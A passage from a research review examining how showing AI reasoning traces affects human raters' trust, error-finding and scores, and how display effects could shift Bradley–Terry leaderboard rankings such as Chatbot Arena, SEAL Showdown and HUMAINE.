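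Raters giving up before they reach the final answer would be the most damaging of the six mechanisms, because their scores would contain no information about that answer. In the data, such a score would look the same as a low score for an output that hit its length limit before reaching an answer. The only evidence that this happens is a remark by one participant in Felder and colleagues' study, who said that useful insights in a raw trace can be missed "because I just give up on reading it".

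That participant was in a one-to-one video session, had no time limit and was reading traces for short problems. People paid to complete a long survey alone have more reason to stop reading early. However, Felder and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people spent on the plain text and the diagrams, so people didn't generally rush through the plain text. Their participants had to answer nine detailed questions about each trace, though, which gave them a reason to keep reading. No one seems to have measured how far ordinary survey raters read into an unseparated output.

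### Working notes judged as finished writing

A trace often refers to the user in the third person and includes remarks that nobody would put in a reply:

> Okay, they want a condolence note. Keep it short? Don't want to sound fake. Mention the dog, people like specifics. Dear Anna, I was so sorry to hear about Biscuit.

The note "people like specifics" is fine in itself, but readers may find it cold, and a rater who thinks the whole text is the reply will find it bizarre.

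There is no direct test of this, but a study of human-like language gives some indirect evidence. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built a measure of how much a text sounds like a person talking. For a text *s*, it is

*HumT(s) = log [ P(he or she said s) / P(it said s) ]*

where *P* is the probability of the phrase according to GPT-2, an older language model. "I love you" scores high and a line of computer code scores low. The team applied the measure to five large collections of paired outputs with a recorded preference. In each collection, the preferred outputs were slightly less human-like, by between 1% and 4%. Greetings were an exception, with a 3% difference in the other direction.

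These differences are small, and the preferred outputs often had other advantages. In one pair, the losing output read "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the winning one explained how to change the user's code. Most people would prefer the second whatever they thought of its tone. Cheng and colleagues therefore also trained a model to sound less human and had people compare its outputs with the original model's on 500 prompts. Raters preferred the less human version for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be chance.

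The raters' comments may be more useful here than their votes. People who preferred the less human-like outputs found them less wordy, and some disliked claims to feelings that a model doesn't have. Wordiness is at least as much a problem in traces as in chatty answers, but the complaint about feelings applies less well, since a trace is more likely to contain "I should double-check" than "I'm so sorry". A trace full of "I" and "hmm" would probably get a high HumT score, but it isn't warm or sociable, unlike most of the human-like text in the study. Some raters liked the original model because it was friendly, and few would describe a raw trace that way.

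Uncertain wording alone seems to do little harm. Park and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Average agreement with the verdict was 3.70 for hedged reasoning and 3.78 for confident reasoning, and average trust was 2.56 and 2.70. Neither difference was significant. Tone did affect how critically people read, with 50% reporting an error when the reasoning was hedged and 41% when it was confident. Hedged reasoning might therefore lower ratings indirectly, by encouraging raters to look for faults.

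Visible thinking can also make a good impression when it is written for the user. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a bad habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. Some saw a short statement of the chatbot's aims before each reply, such as offering "a safe and supportive environment". Those who saw no statement described the chatbot as less warm and felt that it was making little effort. Each statement was a single polished sentence in a separate panel, nearly the opposite of the notes about Anna's dog. So if tone does lower ratings, the cause is more likely to be the careless, private style of raw traces than the visible thinking itself.

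### Recognizing the model

Visible working can lead raters to guess which model wrote an answer, and their opinion of that model can then influence their votes. For example, three questions into a pairwise survey, a rater who has used DeepSeek's website might notice that one output in each pair begins "Okay, let's see" and continues with a page of back-and-forth reasoning, and think they recognize DeepSeek's style.

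This is conjecture, because none of the studies in this section tested whether people could guess which model had written a trace. The gap between R1 and Qwen3 in Levy and colleagues' experiment shows that people can find one model's traces easier to interpret than another's, but not that anyone could tell which model wrote which.

Even if raters can recognize a model, their scores could go up or down, depending on whether they admire it. A wrong guess could also affect the score, because a rater who mistakes Qwen3 for R1 would bring their opinion of R1 to the rating.

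### When visible working helps

The case for showing the working is that raters often can't judge an answer without it. "You'll pay $1,340 in interest" is hard to assess on its own. If the output also shows that 8% of $6,700 is $536 a year, and that two and a half years of this is $1,340, the rater can check the arithmetic and may notice that the question was about three years, not two and a half. The rater would then be right to lower the score. So a lower rating with the trace visible can mean that raters have become more accurate.

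Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people can find errors in a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, using six formats for the reasoning, and kept only problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the traces and asked 50 people, recruited in university classes, to find the faulty step or report that there was none.

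| Format | Found the planted error | False alarms on correct traces | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common result of five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its use | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

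Plain step-by-step reasoning did best by a wide margin. People found nearly every error in it and raised the fewest false alarms. They also rated it highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on it. Slightly more people preferred the format with a plan, where people missed over 40% of the errors.

These percentages come from small samples. Each person judged one trace per format, so no row has more than 50 judgments, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent two and five people. The difference in finding errors, roughly 21 out of 22 against 12 out of 21, is harder to dismiss. The first row means little because a direct answer has few steps in which to plant an error. The last two formats also included factual questions with planted errors, which the others didn't.

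More importantly, Lim and colleagues used step-by-step explanations that the model wrote as part of its response, not raw traces. The explanations averaged about four steps. Nothing in the study suggests that people would find 95% of the errors in a trace that runs for pages and contains several mistakes the model has already corrected.

False alarms may be the most concrete way in which visible working lowers the score of a correct answer. In Park and colleagues' study, 15.5% of people reported an error in reasoning that two annotators had checked and found sound. A longer trace gives readers more chances to do this. As a rough illustration, suppose that 7.7% of readers see a nonexistent error in any four steps, and that each group of four steps is independent of the others. In a trace of 40 steps, the share of readers who see at least one is

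*1 − (1 − 0.077)*<sup>10</sup> *≈ 0.55*

Real readers skim and get tired, so the true figure could be quite different. The benefit of checking doesn't grow in the same way, because a wrong answer may come from a single mistake however long the trace is.

The reader also has to know which steps matter, and people disagree about that. Lim and colleagues asked which step led most directly to the answer and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Plain step-by-step reasoning scored 0.30, and no format scored above 0.37. Two raters could therefore read the same trace equally carefully and base their scores on different parts of it.

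Easy problems also help. In Felder and colleagues' study, 17 of the 18 people who read a raw R1 trace correctly judged whether the final answer was right, and most were very confident. Reading the trace was tiring but didn't mislead them. However, an adult could solve these problems unaided, and the answer was available in its own panel, so the trace may have contributed little to the judgment.

Finally, showing the working helps raters find only the errors that are visible in it. About two-thirds of readers reported an error when Park and colleagues planted a contradiction or an invented detail, but only 39% did when the researchers removed a necessary step. This is a particular problem for surveys that use summaries of the reasoning. A summary is easier to read than a raw trace, but the rater has little chance of noticing a faulty step that it leaves out.

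## What happens to ratings when only the display of reasoning is changed?

In experiments that vary how much reasoning people see, visible reasoning usually raises their opinion of the model or leaves it unchanged. There appears to be no experiment in which people scored the quality of an output with no break between a long raw trace and the answer. In the closest experiment, people judged slightly more of R1's answers correct when they could read its raw traces.

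Unlike the surveys, experiments can isolate the effect of the display because researchers randomly assign people to displays. If one group sees an answer alone and another sees the same answer with reasoning, the difference between their average ratings estimates the effect of showing the reasoning. In practice, other things often change along with the display, such as the model, the waiting time or the number of questions.

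### Higher trust, fewer problems solved

People can like and trust a model more while doing worse with its help. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people in the United States solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They had a chat window beside each problem and had to send the model at least one message before moving on. One group received only the model's answer. A second watched a full reasoning trace appear and could then press a "Final Answer" button. The third received a single message with a summary of the reasoning followed by the answer.

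After the last problem, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5, their experience of using it from −3 to +3, and its usability and their workload from 0 to 100.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
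| User experience | 0.81 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Usability | 78.5 | 76.0 | 77.7 |
| Workload | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more than the answer-only group did. Usability and workload didn't differ significantly. The full-trace group solved fewer problems than either other group, but its members thought they had done just as well.

The full-trace column is harder to interpret because GPT-5's raw traces aren't available, so that group used gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models did equally well, each getting five of the ten right. The models may still differ in how they write and how convincing their mistakes are. The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, since it let people form their own view before seeing the model's answer. That is plausible,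 but it may also have kept some people from looking at the answer at all. The drop of 0.72 problems could come from the model, the trace, the button or a mixture.

How to interpret the drop also depends on how often the models were wrong. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so anyone who copied them all would have scored 5. The answer-only group beat that score by more than one problem, and the full-trace group by less than half a problem. In their written comments, 35% of the full-trace group described using the model as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Seeing the trace may therefore have led people to rely more on the model's answers. If the model had got nine out of ten right, the same reliance would probably have raised their scores.

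The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points and user experience by 0.31, but did not significantly change the number of problems solved. Nearly all of the improvement in experience came from questions about how interesting or exciting the chatbot was, where the average rose from 0.73 to 1.31. The average for questions about clarity and efficiency rose only from 0.89 to 0.94, which could easily be chance.

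Even this comparison is imperfect, because people who saw reasoning also answered three questions about it after every problem, including how useful it was. Answering thirty such questions may have led them to think well of the reasoning, or at least to pay more attention to it.

The summary group came closest in these experiments to seeing an unseparated display, since the reasoning and the answer arrived in one message with the reasoning first. Ratings still rose, but the summary was short and written for users, and there may have been a visible break before the answer, so probably few people had trouble finding the answer.

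### Accepting more of the model's answers

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) counted how often people agreed with an AI instead of asking how much they trusted it. They had 752 people play hiring managers for 40 rounds. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged new candidates, each with a score for education and one for experience. In the last 20 rounds they also saw a score for personality fit, which they knew the AI didn't have. In every round they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents.

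One group saw only a spinning icon and the words "AI is thinking", another saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs. In the first half, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time with no reasoning, 90.0% with one paragraph and 90.7% with three. In the second half, when the AI had less information than they did, the figures were 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%. Agreement was about the same with three paragraphs as with one. The increases over no reasoning were statistically significant, except for one paragraph in the first half (*p* = 0.053).

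The personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning led people to neglect what only they knew. The agreement rates support this, but some of the difference may arise because the groups shown reasoning started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve. Chen and colleagues say that showing the AI's reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half of the experiment, when following the AI was a good policy.

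Chen and colleagues produced the "extensive" reasoning by using a prompt to rewrite Gemini's reasoning as three paragraphs, each giving one reason for the decision. The prompt asked for a first-person narrative that reads "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". All three paragraphs argued for the same conclusion, so readers saw what looked like thinking aloud, but without any wrong turns.

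Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used raw traces. They had R1 answer physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who would know the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

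The study had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's raw trace, the third a summary of it, the fourth an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth arguments for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
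| All answers judged correct | 57.3% | 64.5% | 58.5% | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| Right answers judged correct | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers judged correct | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |

These were real chains of thought. In the one that Palod and colleagues print, R1 starts to state a rule about integrals, stops to derive it, writes "But wait" and checks it again. The text ends with R1 working through how to format the letter A for a computer.

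Reasoning traces seem to have helped people judge answers a little in the study by Palod and colleagues. The researchers conclude instead that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't support that. With the raw trace, people accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest in the group that saw no reasoning. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same pool of people.

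Even that is uncertain with so few people. If each group made 200 independent judgments, the rise in overall acceptance between the answer-only group and the raw-trace group is

*7.2 ± 1.96 × √(0.573 × 0.427 / 200 + 0.645 × 0.355 / 200) × 100 ≈ 7.2 ± 9.5 percentage points*

The true margin is probably wider because each person made eight of the judgments. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a small fall to a large rise.

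The average also hides a large split. After judging each answer, people said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. In the raw-trace group, they judged 86.7% of answers correct when they found the trace helpful and only 35.6% when they didn't. They found the trace unhelpful 43.5% of the time. The 35.6% is more than 20 points below the rate for people shown no trace, but confusing traces may not have caused that gap, because someone who has already decided that an answer is wrong has a reason to call its trace unhelpful. The summary group split in the same way, at 77.3% and 25.0%, so the messiness of raw traces can't be the whole explanation.

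### Where the reasoning appears

If separating the reasoning from the answer matters, moving the same reasoning around the screen should change people's ratings. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar change. Its 68 participants saw six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, each with a yes-or-no answer and a rationale of a few sentences. One group saw the rationale at the same time as the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to reveal it.

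People's average trust in the information, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.92 when the rationale appeared at once, 3.91 when it came after a delay and 4.03 when it was behind the button. They accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, respectively. Trust in the model and confidence in the decision were also similar, and none of the differences was significant.

Sun and colleagues' result is weak evidence that presentation doesn't matter. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the 0.11-point difference in trust between the button and the immediate display has a margin of error of about 0.4. The entire effect on trust that Fernandes and colleagues found was about 0.2, so Sun and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

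The rationales were also too short for their position to matter much, since a reader can take in three or four sentences about Miami at a glance. Hiding 3,000 words of reasoning behind a button makes more difference to the reader, but Sun and colleagues tested nothing that long. They also had no group without a rationale, so their experiment can't show whether adding one raises or lowers ratings.

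### What the reasoning contains

Sun and colleagues also varied the content of the rationale, which did change people's ratings. Each participant saw three sound and three flawed rationales. The flawed rationale about Miami placed the city in California and then on the Atlantic, but still ended with the right answer. Flaws lowered trust in the information from 4.09 to 3.81 and acceptance of the answer from 94% to 86%.

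Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence, and others with one expressing doubt, such as "I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question". Average trust was 4.14 after a confident sentence, 3.97 with no such sentence and 3.75 after a doubtful one. People accepted 96%, 91% and 84% of the answers, respectively.

This is some of the best evidence that visible reasoning can lower the rating of an unchanged answer, and raw traces contain plenty of mistakes and doubt. But hedges such as "perhaps" made no significant difference in Park and colleagues' study. Both results could hold if people discount hedges scattered through an argument but respond to doubt about the reasoning as a whole. Sun and colleagues' participants also saw all three kinds of ending, which would have made the doubtful one stand out.

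Many traces also correct their own mistakes, which the flawed rationales didn't clearly do. Some participants said they liked seeing an AI correct itself but were bothered when its reasoning didn't match the answer. One became more wary because "the final answer seemed more right, while reasoning said something else".

Cox and colleagues studied a chatbot that stated its aims before giving personal advice. Of the 234 participants, one group saw statements emphasizing emotional support, another saw statements emphasizing expertise, and a third saw none. The instructions for generating the reply were the same in every group.

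| | No thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy, 0–100 | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Understanding and trust, 0–100 | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Warmth, 1–7 | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence, 1–7 | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Compared with showing no thinking, the emotional statements significantly raised ratings of empathy and warmth, and the expert ones significantly raised ratings of understanding and trust. People seem to have credited the chatbot with the qualities displayed in its thinking. Neither kind of thinking significantly changed ratings of competence, the scale closest to the quality of the answer.

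The statements raised some participants' expectations, and the replies, which were only one or two sentences long, disappointed them. After the chatbot promised expert guidance, one person complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". A long trace that ends in a one-line answer might cause the same disappointment, but Cox and colleagues didn't test this.

Even a neat argument for a correct answer can lower the answer's rating. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to 100 commonsense questions on a scale from 1 to 5. For one question, about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer, and its argument for the bedroom was that bedrooms are private and quiet.

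With the arguments, the average rating of right answers fell from 4.10 to 3.84 in one collection of questions and from 4.35 to 3.91 in the other. Ratings of wrong answers rose by 0.47 and 0.45, respectively. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious.

That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison has weaknesses. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so people weren't randomly assigned to see an argument or not. A rating near the top of the scale also has more room to fall than to rise. In the first collection, the overall change in ratings wasn't quite significant (*p* = 0.069).

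Palta and colleagues' arguments made right and wrong answers look more alike, whereas Palod and colleagues' traces made them easier to tell apart. The readers' own knowledge may explain the difference. Anyone can judge whether a bedroom is private, so an argument adds little except a reason to reconsider, but few high school graduates can judge a hard integral on their own, so a trace may help them.

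Palod and colleagues' data give this idea some support. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, 46.7% of judgments were accurate with the answer alone and 58.9% with the raw trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0% were accurate with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. But the second comparison must be based on few judgments, because Palod and colleagues chose problems that most participants couldn't solve.

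### Does any experiment test the disputed case?

The table compares what people saw and rated in each experiment. "Up" and "down" are relative to seeing no reasoning, except in the row for Sun and colleagues, who compared three ways of presenting it.

| Experiment | Reasoning shown | Relation to the answer | What people rated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, summary | Summary of GPT-5's reasoning | Same message, reasoning first | Trust, experience, usability | Trust and experience up, usability unchanged |
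| Fernandes and colleagues, full trace | Raw gpt-oss-20b trace | Answer behind a button | Trust, experience, usability | Trust and experience up, usability unchanged |
| Palod and colleagues | Raw R1 trace | Trace accompanied the answer | Whether the answer was correct | Up, but within the margin of error |
| Chen and colleagues | One or three tidy reasons | Reasoning ended with the decision | Agreement with the AI | Up |
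| Sun and colleagues | Rationale of a few sentences | At once, delayed or behind a button | Trust, acceptance | No significant difference |
| Cox and colleagues | Short statement of aims | Separate panel | Empathy, warmth, competence | Empathy and warmth up with emotional statements, competence unchanged |
| Palta and colleagues | Short argument | Argument accompanied the answer | Plausibility | Down for right answers, up for wrong ones |

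The disputed case combines a long raw trace, no boundary before the answer and a score for quality, and none of these experiments has all three. Palod and colleagues come closest because they used raw traces and asked about the answer itself. However, their participants judged only whether the answer was correct, which leaves out clarity, concision and everything else a quality score might cover. The answer was also a letter or a number, so participants were unlikely to mistake the trace for part of it.

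Fernandes and colleagues' full-trace group also saw raw traces, but the button clearly separated the answer from the trace. Participants rated the AI as a whole after using it for about 50 minutes. They had problems to solve and a reason to want help, unlike someone scoring forty outputs from a list.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the reasoning continued into the decision without a break, as it would in an unseparated display. But the reasoning was at most a few neat paragraphs, and participants gave no ratings and only chose whether to follow the recommendation. Cox and colleagues' experiment is the furthest from the disputed case because it had no step-by-step reasoning and put its statements in a separate panel.

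It would be a mistake to combine these results and conclude that a long, unseparated trace must be harmless. Compared with showing the answer alone, its display effect is

*d(long and joined) = d(long but separated) + d(short but joined) − d(short and separated) + interaction*

where the interaction is whatever extra effect length has when nothing marks off the answer. The experiments give rough estimates of some of the first three terms, for different ratings and different models. They give none of the interaction, which could be the largest term. People can ignore a long trace in its own panel, and they can read a short summary in a few seconds even if it runs into the answer. Only when the trace is both long and joined to the answer do they have to search through it to find what they are supposed to rate.

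### Does the reasoning have to be tidy?

The evidence may mean that visible reasoning generally improves people's opinion of a model, or that it does so only when the reasoning is tidy and clearly separated from the answer.

Raw traces did about as well as tidy text on trust and acceptance in the two experiments that used them. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, the full trace and the summary raised trust and experience by similar amounts, although the two groups used different models. Palod and colleagues' participants found the raw trace helpful only 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the argument in the answer's favor, yet they accepted almost the same share of answers in the two groups. So a trace that people find less helpful doesn't necessarily make them accept fewer answers. These results suggest that reasoning doesn't have to be tidy, but it may still have to be clearly separated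 from the answer, because the answer was easy to find in both experiments.

Lim and colleagues' ratings partly support each reading. In their comparison of six reasoning formats, average willingness to rely on the output was 3.32 out of 5 for the direct answer and 3.37 to 4.04 for the five formats with more reasoning. But only plain step-by-step reasoning was easier to understand than the direct answer, at 4.12 against 3.66. The four more elaborate formats scored 3.08 to 3.62. Even the most elaborate format was much shorter and neater than a raw trace, so a raw trace could well score lower for ease of understanding and still make people more willing to rely on the output.

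Felder and colleagues varied the layout of R1's traces but not the reasoning itself. The median rating for logical soundness was 4 out of 5 for the plain text and one diagram, and 5 for the other diagram. With 18 participants, this is only weak evidence that better organization improves people's opinion of the reasoning, and it is little evidence about their opinion of the answer.

Neither reading explains every result. Palta and colleagues' arguments were tidy but lowered the ratings of correct answers. Sun and colleagues' flawed rationales were as short and orderly as the sound ones, yet people trusted them less. It may matter more whether readers can already judge the answer and whether they notice something wrong in the reasoning. A trace would then help most with answers that are hard to check and do the most harm where a reader could easily judge the answer alone. This explanation fits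 most of these results, but it was made up after the fact, and no experiment was designed to test it.

The evidence favors neither reading for a long trace that runs into its answer. The general reading predicts a higher score and has some support from raw traces. The narrower one predicts that the benefit will disappear or reverse, and it has some support from the heavy workload that Bhambri and colleagues measured for raw traces. But Fernandes and colleagues' full-trace group reported no more workload than the others. The tasks may explain this difference, since Bhambri and colleagues' participants had to read the traces to rate them, while Fernandes and colleagues' participants could skim the trace and press the button. Even so, 19 of the 183 complained that it was long or confusing, and one had asked the model to "dumb it down".

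## How far can display move a ranking, and can statistics correct it?

A modest display effect can reverse the order of two models that are close in quality. Statistics can correct for this effect only if some models appear both with and without their traces. The operators of the large public rankings don't say what their voters saw.

### A rating scale

Any single rating has three parts:

*rating = q + d + e*

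As before, *q* is the answer's own score and *d* is the display effect. The new term, *e*, is noise, such as one rater's unusual strictness. Noise averages out over many raters, but the display effect doesn't, because everyone who rates the model sees the same display. The model's average therefore settles near *q + d*.

A large effect doesn't require every rater to dislike traces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A's answers merit 4.1 out of 5, but 30% of raters judge the trace instead and give it 2.9. A's average is

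*0.7 × 4.1 + 0.3 × 2.9 = 3.74*

so the display effect is −0.36. Model B, which shows only its answers, averages 3.9 and finishes ahead, although A's answers are better by 0.2. The order reverses as soon as more than one rater in six judges the trace.

The average doesn't show this split, but the spread of the scores may. If A's scores would otherwise have had a standard deviation of 0.8, mixing the two kinds of rater raises it to about 0.97. An unusually wide spread for one model is a good reason to check what raters saw, though a model that is excellent on some questions and poor on others would also have a wide spread.

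Showing the trace can also raise a model's rating. Judging by the experiments, an increase may be more likely than a decrease in a survey.

### Pairwise votes

Most public rankings use votes between two outputs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. Each model has a strength, *β*, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e*<sup>−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)</sup>*)*

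Equal strengths give 50%. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

In a second invented example, A's answers give it a true lead of 0.30, so it should win 57% of votes. Showing A's trace lowers its rating by 0.50, so the measured difference becomes −0.20 and A wins only 45%. The effect is the same as if 22% of voters always chose B and the rest voted as before.

Rankings usually convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, 0.50 is about 87 points, which is a lot in a real ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from votes in a chat app, where users occasionally compare replies from two unnamed models. At launch, its 13 models spanned 120 points, from 1,113 for GPT-5 Chat to 993 for o4-mini. If Scale AI used the conventional conversion, an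 87-point penalty would move Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to eleventh.

### How style control works

Analysts already try to correct rankings for one kind of display difference, the style of the answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control to a public website where anyone can vote between two anonymous models. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

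*log-odds that A wins = β*<sub>A</sub> *− β*<sub>B</sub> *+ γz*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses. *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *γ* measures how much that difference matters to voters. For length, they used

*z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)*

so that a gap of 20 tokens counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. Three more features covered headings, bold text and lists.

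Software estimates *γ* and all the strengths together. This works because the length gap between two models' answers varies from question to question. If A tends to win when its answer is longer and lose when it is shorter, the best-fitting *γ* is positive. The strengths then estimate how people would vote if the answers had the same length and formatting.

Length mattered much more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

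Scale AI's version controls for length, formatting, loading time and whether one of the models was already in the user's conversation. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also preferred more heavily formatted responses and slower ones. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

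The table gives each model's rank at launch under different adjustments. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margin of error, so ties are common.

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
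| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The adjustments made a bigger difference after Scale AI added more models. In November 2025, the *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 ranked 22 models with and without style control. The controls moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 12th and DeepSeek R1 from 13th to 21st, while o3 rose from 17th to 11th. These shifts show that the order of current models can depend heavily on what the analyst adjusts for, but they don't measure the effect of showing a trace.

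### HUMAINE

HUMAINE, a project of the research recruitment company Prolific, adjusts for differences between voters instead of differences in the text. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or declared a tie on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, trust and safety, and overall preference.

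The team fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties:

*P(A wins) = e*<sup>η</sup> */ Z,  P(tie) = ν / Z,  P(B wins) = e*<sup>−η</sup> */ Z*

where *Z = e*<sup>η</sup> *+ ν + e*<sup>−η</sup>. The size of *ν* sets how common ties are, and A's advantage is

*η = θ*<sub>A</sub> *− θ*<sub>B</sub> *+ (u*<sub>A</sub> *− u*<sub>B</sub>*) / √3*

Here *θ* is a model's general skill on one dimension, and *u* is the sum of adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The statistical model is hierarchical: it estimates the adjustments for related groups together and pulls them toward zero where the evidence for a difference is weak. The team then weighted the groups to match census data.

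None of these terms represents what was on the screen. If a visible trace put everyone off equally, the penalty would lower *θ*, and the model would look less skilled. If it put off older people more, part of the penalty would appear as a difference between age groups. Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. The age groups may like different answers or react differently to a visible trace, and these results can't distinguish between the two.

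Asking about five dimensions gives only limited help in detecting the effect of a trace. It would provide a useful clue if a trace lowered the vote for communication style and raised the vote for reasoning, but people mostly record one general impression. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, a single factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the five ratings, and at least one dimension contradicted the overall choice in only about 17% of decisive votes.

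Prolific has since built an experimental ranking that removes the influence of length, flattery and unfounded confidence. It correlates at 0.99 with the ordinary ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, drops from 5th to 10th. In Prolific's data, longer responses were slightly less likely to win, the opposite of the pattern on Showdown. The two projects measured length differently and had different voters and tasks, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

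### What do voters see?

No documentation shows whether voters on these platforms saw any reasoning. Scale AI's technical report describes two responses appearing side by side as the models write them, with the names hidden, but doesn't mention traces. Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* says only that the comparisons are blind, and Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, explains who votes and that voting is optional. Voters can't have seen the raw traces of o3 or GPT-5, which OpenAI doesn't release, but they could have seen R1's if the app displayed them.

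Petrova and colleagues ran HUMAINE's models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and kept its default settings. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, the service by default returns the trace in a separate "reasoning" field for most models, though not for OpenAI's o-series. The researchers don't say whether their interface displayed that field. If it did, participants would have seen R1's trace but nothing comparable for o3. Otherwise they would have seen no traces, unless some leaked into the answer field.

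The *FAQ* for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) explains when voters learn the models' names, but not whether or how they see reasoning traces. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 42 thinking models with 97 non-thinking ones after applying style control. Without knowing how the traces were displayed, we can't tell whether the display accounts for part of any gap between the two groups. Commercial evaluations can also omit this information. Surge AI, for example, describes a blind comparison of a Microsoft reasoning model on 1,276 tasks without saying whether raters saw the model's reasoning.

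A reasoning model can rank low even when its raw trace isn't on display. On Showdown with style control, GPT-5 ranked lower at higher reasoning effort: 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Without the control, low and medium effort tied for 18th, and high effort came 20th. Its raw trace wasn't available, so voters were presumably reacting to the answers, or perhaps to the wait. Scale AI also had annotators write prompts to test GPT-5 against other models. GPT-5 won only 25% of its decisive comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and o4-mini was the only model it beat more often than not.

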